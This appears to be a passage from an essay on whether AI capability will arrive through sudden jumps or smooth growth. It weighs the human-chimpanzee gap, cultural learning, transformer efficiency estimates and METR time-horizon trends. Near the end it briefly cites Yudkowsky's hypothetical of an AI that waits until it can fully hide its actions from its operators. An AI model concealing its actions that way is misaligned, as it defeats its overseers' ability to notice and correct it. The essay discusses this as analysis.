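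The objection works less well against the chimpanzee argument, because a chimpanzee isn't a broken human. In reply to a reader, Grace accepted that the gap between the best chimpanzee and the best human appears to come from improvements in design, and that the gap in design should be fairly small if selection for intelligence had been weak. Her argument still shows that a close resemblance between two brains or two genomes is a bad measure of the work needed to get from one to the other.

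### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano's main reply, in a 2018 essay, is that evolution was not selecting for anything like human capability until late. Selection favoured chimpanzees that fed themselves, found mates and raised young. Designing tools or adding to a stock of knowledge would have done little to help an individual chimpanzee, so simple changes that improved those abilities could have gone unselected for millions of years. Once our ancestors' way of life made those abilities useful, selection could favour such changes in quick succession.

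Christiano expects AI developers to find the easy improvements as they go, because they want useful systems at every stage. He adds that even in humans, sharing knowledge mostly benefits the group, while selection acts mainly on individuals. As with Merge, a change can increase capability far more than it increases the number of offspring.

Yudkowsky answered that this may explain why the leap came when it did, but that designs with such leaps still exist. A system with 19 of the 20 crucial ideas need not have 95 per cent of the ability. He gave the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which added little to existing techniques but broke the trend in how well computers played. He also accused Christiano of treating smooth progress as the default without evidence. I think Christiano's reply weakens the human case as evidence for a jump but doesn't make it evidence against one,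 so his expectation of smooth progress needs other evidence, such as the history of other technologies.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo split Christiano's reply into two claims and gave each a rough probability. He put 50 per cent on the claim that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30 per cent on the claim that developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement. Christiano's reply holds only if both are true, which has a 15 per cent chance if the claims are independent.

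On the first claim, Ngo considered three reasons why other animals have so little culture:

- **Nobody selected for it (45 per cent).** This is Christiano's explanation. Language needs a listener as well as a speaker, so one talented animal gains little.
- **It would not have been useful (40 per cent).** Culture may pay only for animals that already have good memories and social skills.
- **It was too complex (15 per cent).** Learning a language may depend on abilities that took a long time to evolve.

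Simple arithmetic supports the explanation based on usefulness. If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through about ten people on average before somebody gets it wrong. At 95 per cent it passes through 20, and at 99 per cent through 100. So as animals gradually get better at copying, culture becomes much more valuable over a narrow range of accuracy, even without a large change in their design.

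If culture was too complex for chimpanzees, then the change that led to it was not small, and premise 3 seems doubtful. Ngo still counts this explanation in favour of rapid AI progress, because a difficult new ability may become easy to add once a system has the prerequisites.

Something like this has already happened in AI. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, so a model that never succeeds doesn't improve. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that this method, which had been of limited use, began to work partly because better data had brought language models to the threshold where they succeeded some of the time.

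Ngo was more sceptical of the claim about developers. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised early versions in their book *Perceptrons*. Developers also leave the detailed design to an automatic training process. They may train for whatever is easiest to measure and hope that broader abilities follow, in which case they could overlook important abilities for much the same reason that evolution did.

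Recent tests give this worry some support. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations and to score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the models' evaluations useful, and that the models scored the arguments less well than people did. The models improved much more on tasks that a computer can check, which are also the easiest to train on. So developers don't select equally for everything useful. A neglected ability could therefore improve suddenly, although judgement could also just keep improving while lagging behind coding.

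### Culture as the explanation for the human leap

The largest known rise in human capability happened without much change in the brain. People 50,000 years ago had brains of modern size and, on most of the evidence, full language. Their descendants can edit genes almost entirely because of accumulated knowledge. Joseph Henrich, whose model of cultural learning appeared earlier, argues that even much of the apparent intelligence that sets individual humans apart from apes comes from what they learn from others.

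In a well-known 2007 study, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged about two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantity and cause, but much better at learning by watching someone else. This suggests that social learning is the first area in which humans outperform other apes. It doesn't mean that an adult human without culture would think like a chimpanzee, because toddlers still have years of brain development ahead of them.

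If culture caused the human leap, AI is unlikely to repeat it in the same form. Chimpanzees had no large store of accumulated knowledge to learn from, so better learning gave them little, and without better learners no such store could develop. Humans overcame this problem, but language models never faced it, because developers trained them from the beginning on an enormous stock of human writing. Each improvement lets a model make somewhat better use of the same stock. By 2021 Ngo himself had come to think that a sharp cultural shift partly explained the human leap and would be missing from AI training.

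A small change that unlocks culture still has an enormous effect, and AI systems might cross a similar threshold, for example by learning reliably from one another's work. I think this is a good reason not to rule out thresholds. But the human threshold, wherever it was, didn't produce sudden mastery. People made beads and engraved ochre for tens of thousands of years before their inventions accumulated reliably, so an observer at the time would have had plenty of warning. Models of population size and contact can explain at least some of that delay.

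The AI researcher Quintin Pope gave the most detailed version of the cultural reply in 2023. He compared evolution to a process that trains billions of learners and then deletes nearly everything they have learned. A brain that makes two small adjustments a second makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, while natural selection adjusts the genome once in that generation. Before culture, the brain's adjustments disappeared at death and only the genetic one carried over. If culture preserves even one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do.

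Pope concludes that human capability jumped because culture preserved a vast amount of learning that had previously been lost with each generation. AI developers have no comparable source of gains, because they already use most of their computing to train the model itself and keep the result. He therefore thinks human evolution provides no evidence about sudden jumps in AI capability.

That conclusion is too strong, since it assumes that culture explains nearly all of the jump, and changes to the brain may also have mattered. Current AI systems also lose some of what they learn. A model that works on a programming task for a day may learn a lot about it, but much of that disappears when the session ends unless someone saves notes or uses the results in training. Better ways to keep such knowledge could bring rapid gains. But developers already train on a lot of model output, so the amount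 of knowledge still being lost is probably far smaller than in the evolutionary case Pope describes. Pope also accepts that AI could take off quickly by other routes, such as AI systems doing AI research.

### How much AI progress came from single changes

The history of AI is now long enough to test whether one design change can produce a jump in capability. The best candidate is the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Most earlier language models were recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which processes text one piece at a time and keeps a running summary. A transformer can relate all the pieces of a passage to one another directly.

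Researchers measure the gain from a new AI design by how much computing it saves. If the design reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computing, the gain is tenfold. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a statistical model to 103 transformers and 127 other models, and estimated that the transformer brought a gain of about sevenfold. That was roughly 20 per cent of nine years' progress in algorithms on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years' worth. They warned that the estimate could be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use more computing.

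Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models of both kinds at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew as the models improved, from 7.9-fold at an easy level of performance to 29-fold at a harder one. Extending the trend gives an advantage of about 77-fold with 2017 computing budgets, and 352-fold for an early form of the transformer alone with 2023 budgets. On these estimates, the early transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the gains the team could explain between 2012 and 2023. The next largest gain came from better balancing model size against the amount of training text, known as Chinchilla scaling. The many smaller changes the team tested contributed little.

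Gundlach and colleagues describe the progress as "more punctuated" than a smooth exponential would suggest, which gives Yudkowsky's view some support. To judge the size of the jumps, we can compare each gain with the growth in computing that developers were buying anyway. The computing used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. In the last column below, I convert each gain at that rate.

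| Change | Estimate from | Saving in computing | Equivalent growth in computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, at 2017 budgets | Gundlach and colleagues | 77-fold | 3.1 years |
| LSTM to early transformer, at 2023 budgets | Gundlach and colleagues | 352-fold | 4.2 years |
| Chinchilla scaling, at 2023 budgets | Gundlach and colleagues | 3.7-fold | 11 months |
| LSTM to transformer, all models together | Ho and colleagues | 7-fold | 1.4 years |

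The transformer, the most important architectural change in modern AI, was equivalent to only a few years of ordinary growth in computing. Grace looked for discontinuities equivalent to at least 15 years of progress, and knew of about five in the history of technology. The transformer falls well short of that threshold by this measure, although a saving in computing isn't the same as a gain in what a system can do. Developers gained the extra advantage at 2023 budgets gradually after 2017, as they built larger models.

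The dependence on scale also bears on Ngo's question of whether computing and insight are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, steady growth in computing smooths over the irregular arrival of good ideas, but if they are complements, an idea that arrives late has more computing to work with and causes a bigger jump. The transformer looks like a complement. On these estimates, if nobody had thought of it until 2023, switching to it would have made AI development hundreds of times more efficient at once. Developers could still be missing an idea of that kind today. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such changes may look unimpressive in small experiments, so developers could overlook one for years.

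These figures need a good deal of caution. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, objects in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that Gundlach's team extrapolates results from small models across about five orders of magnitude of computing. The team acknowledges that researchers have put less work into tuning large LSTMs than transformers, so better tuning might narrow the gap. Their study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning.

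Since the transformer, better data seems to have saved more computing than better designs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model design and one public collection of text for each of several years from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. The newest data reduced the computing needed 12-fold compared with the oldest, and the newest design reduced it 3.7-fold. They don't dismiss work on design, because much of it went into keeping very large training runs from breaking down, which is essential to progress but not a source of sudden jumps. Careful selection of data may also matter less for large models than for the small ones they trained.

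### Rapid growth without a jump

METR's best-known measure of AI capability is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The best public models had time horizons of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, they had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

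This is extremely fast, but it isn't a discontinuity. If the best model today has a horizon of 27 hours, the trend predicts 54 hours in 3.6 months. A model that reached 270 hours by then would be five times above the trend and about eight months ahead of it. A jump has to be larger to count as a break when the ordinary trend is faster. If horizons were doubling only every seven months, a model five times above the trend would be 16 months ahead.

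The record does show a change of pace. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of an earlier update, puts growth before 2024 at about threefold a year. It attributes the faster rate since then to reinforcement learning, and predicts that growth will slow again once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing. Growth of threefold a year gives a ninefold increase over two years, compared with a hundredfold increase at tenfold a year. Someone who saw only the first and last models would think that capability had jumped, but the models released in between show a steep climb. Archaeologists have far fewer data points, so a climb spread over 10,000 years could look like a leap if they had found nothing from the middle of it.

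The curve is limited evidence because it measures capability in hours of human work, which is only one possible scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* that benchmarks can usually tell us which of two models is better but not by how much. A small rise in score could reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. The human case has the same weakness. We might measure capability by tools, population or scientific knowledge, and each would give the leap a different date and size.

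Steady progress in ability can also have sudden effects. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that wants to act without its operators noticing. It has good reason to wait while it can hide only 95 per cent of what it is doing, but not once it can hide everything. A smooth curve of time horizons would give little warning of that change. Ngo notes that effects in the economy may be smoother because people can fill the gaps in what an AI can do. An animal has to manage everything itself, whereas a model that writes good code but plans badly is still useful to someone who plans well.

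The strongest recent evidence for a change of pace concerns AI systems that help build their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines internal data at the AI company Anthropic. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the difference. Outsiders can't check the reasoning properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

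This feedback resembles the one between better tools and growing populations. It could make AI far more capable in a short time without any design change as dramatic as the proposed language mutation. But Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's findings strongly support the claim that AI will soon automate AI research and only moderately support the claim that progress will then keep accelerating. If the best new algorithms show their value only in ever larger training runs, as the transformer did, automated researchers will still have to wait for more computing power.
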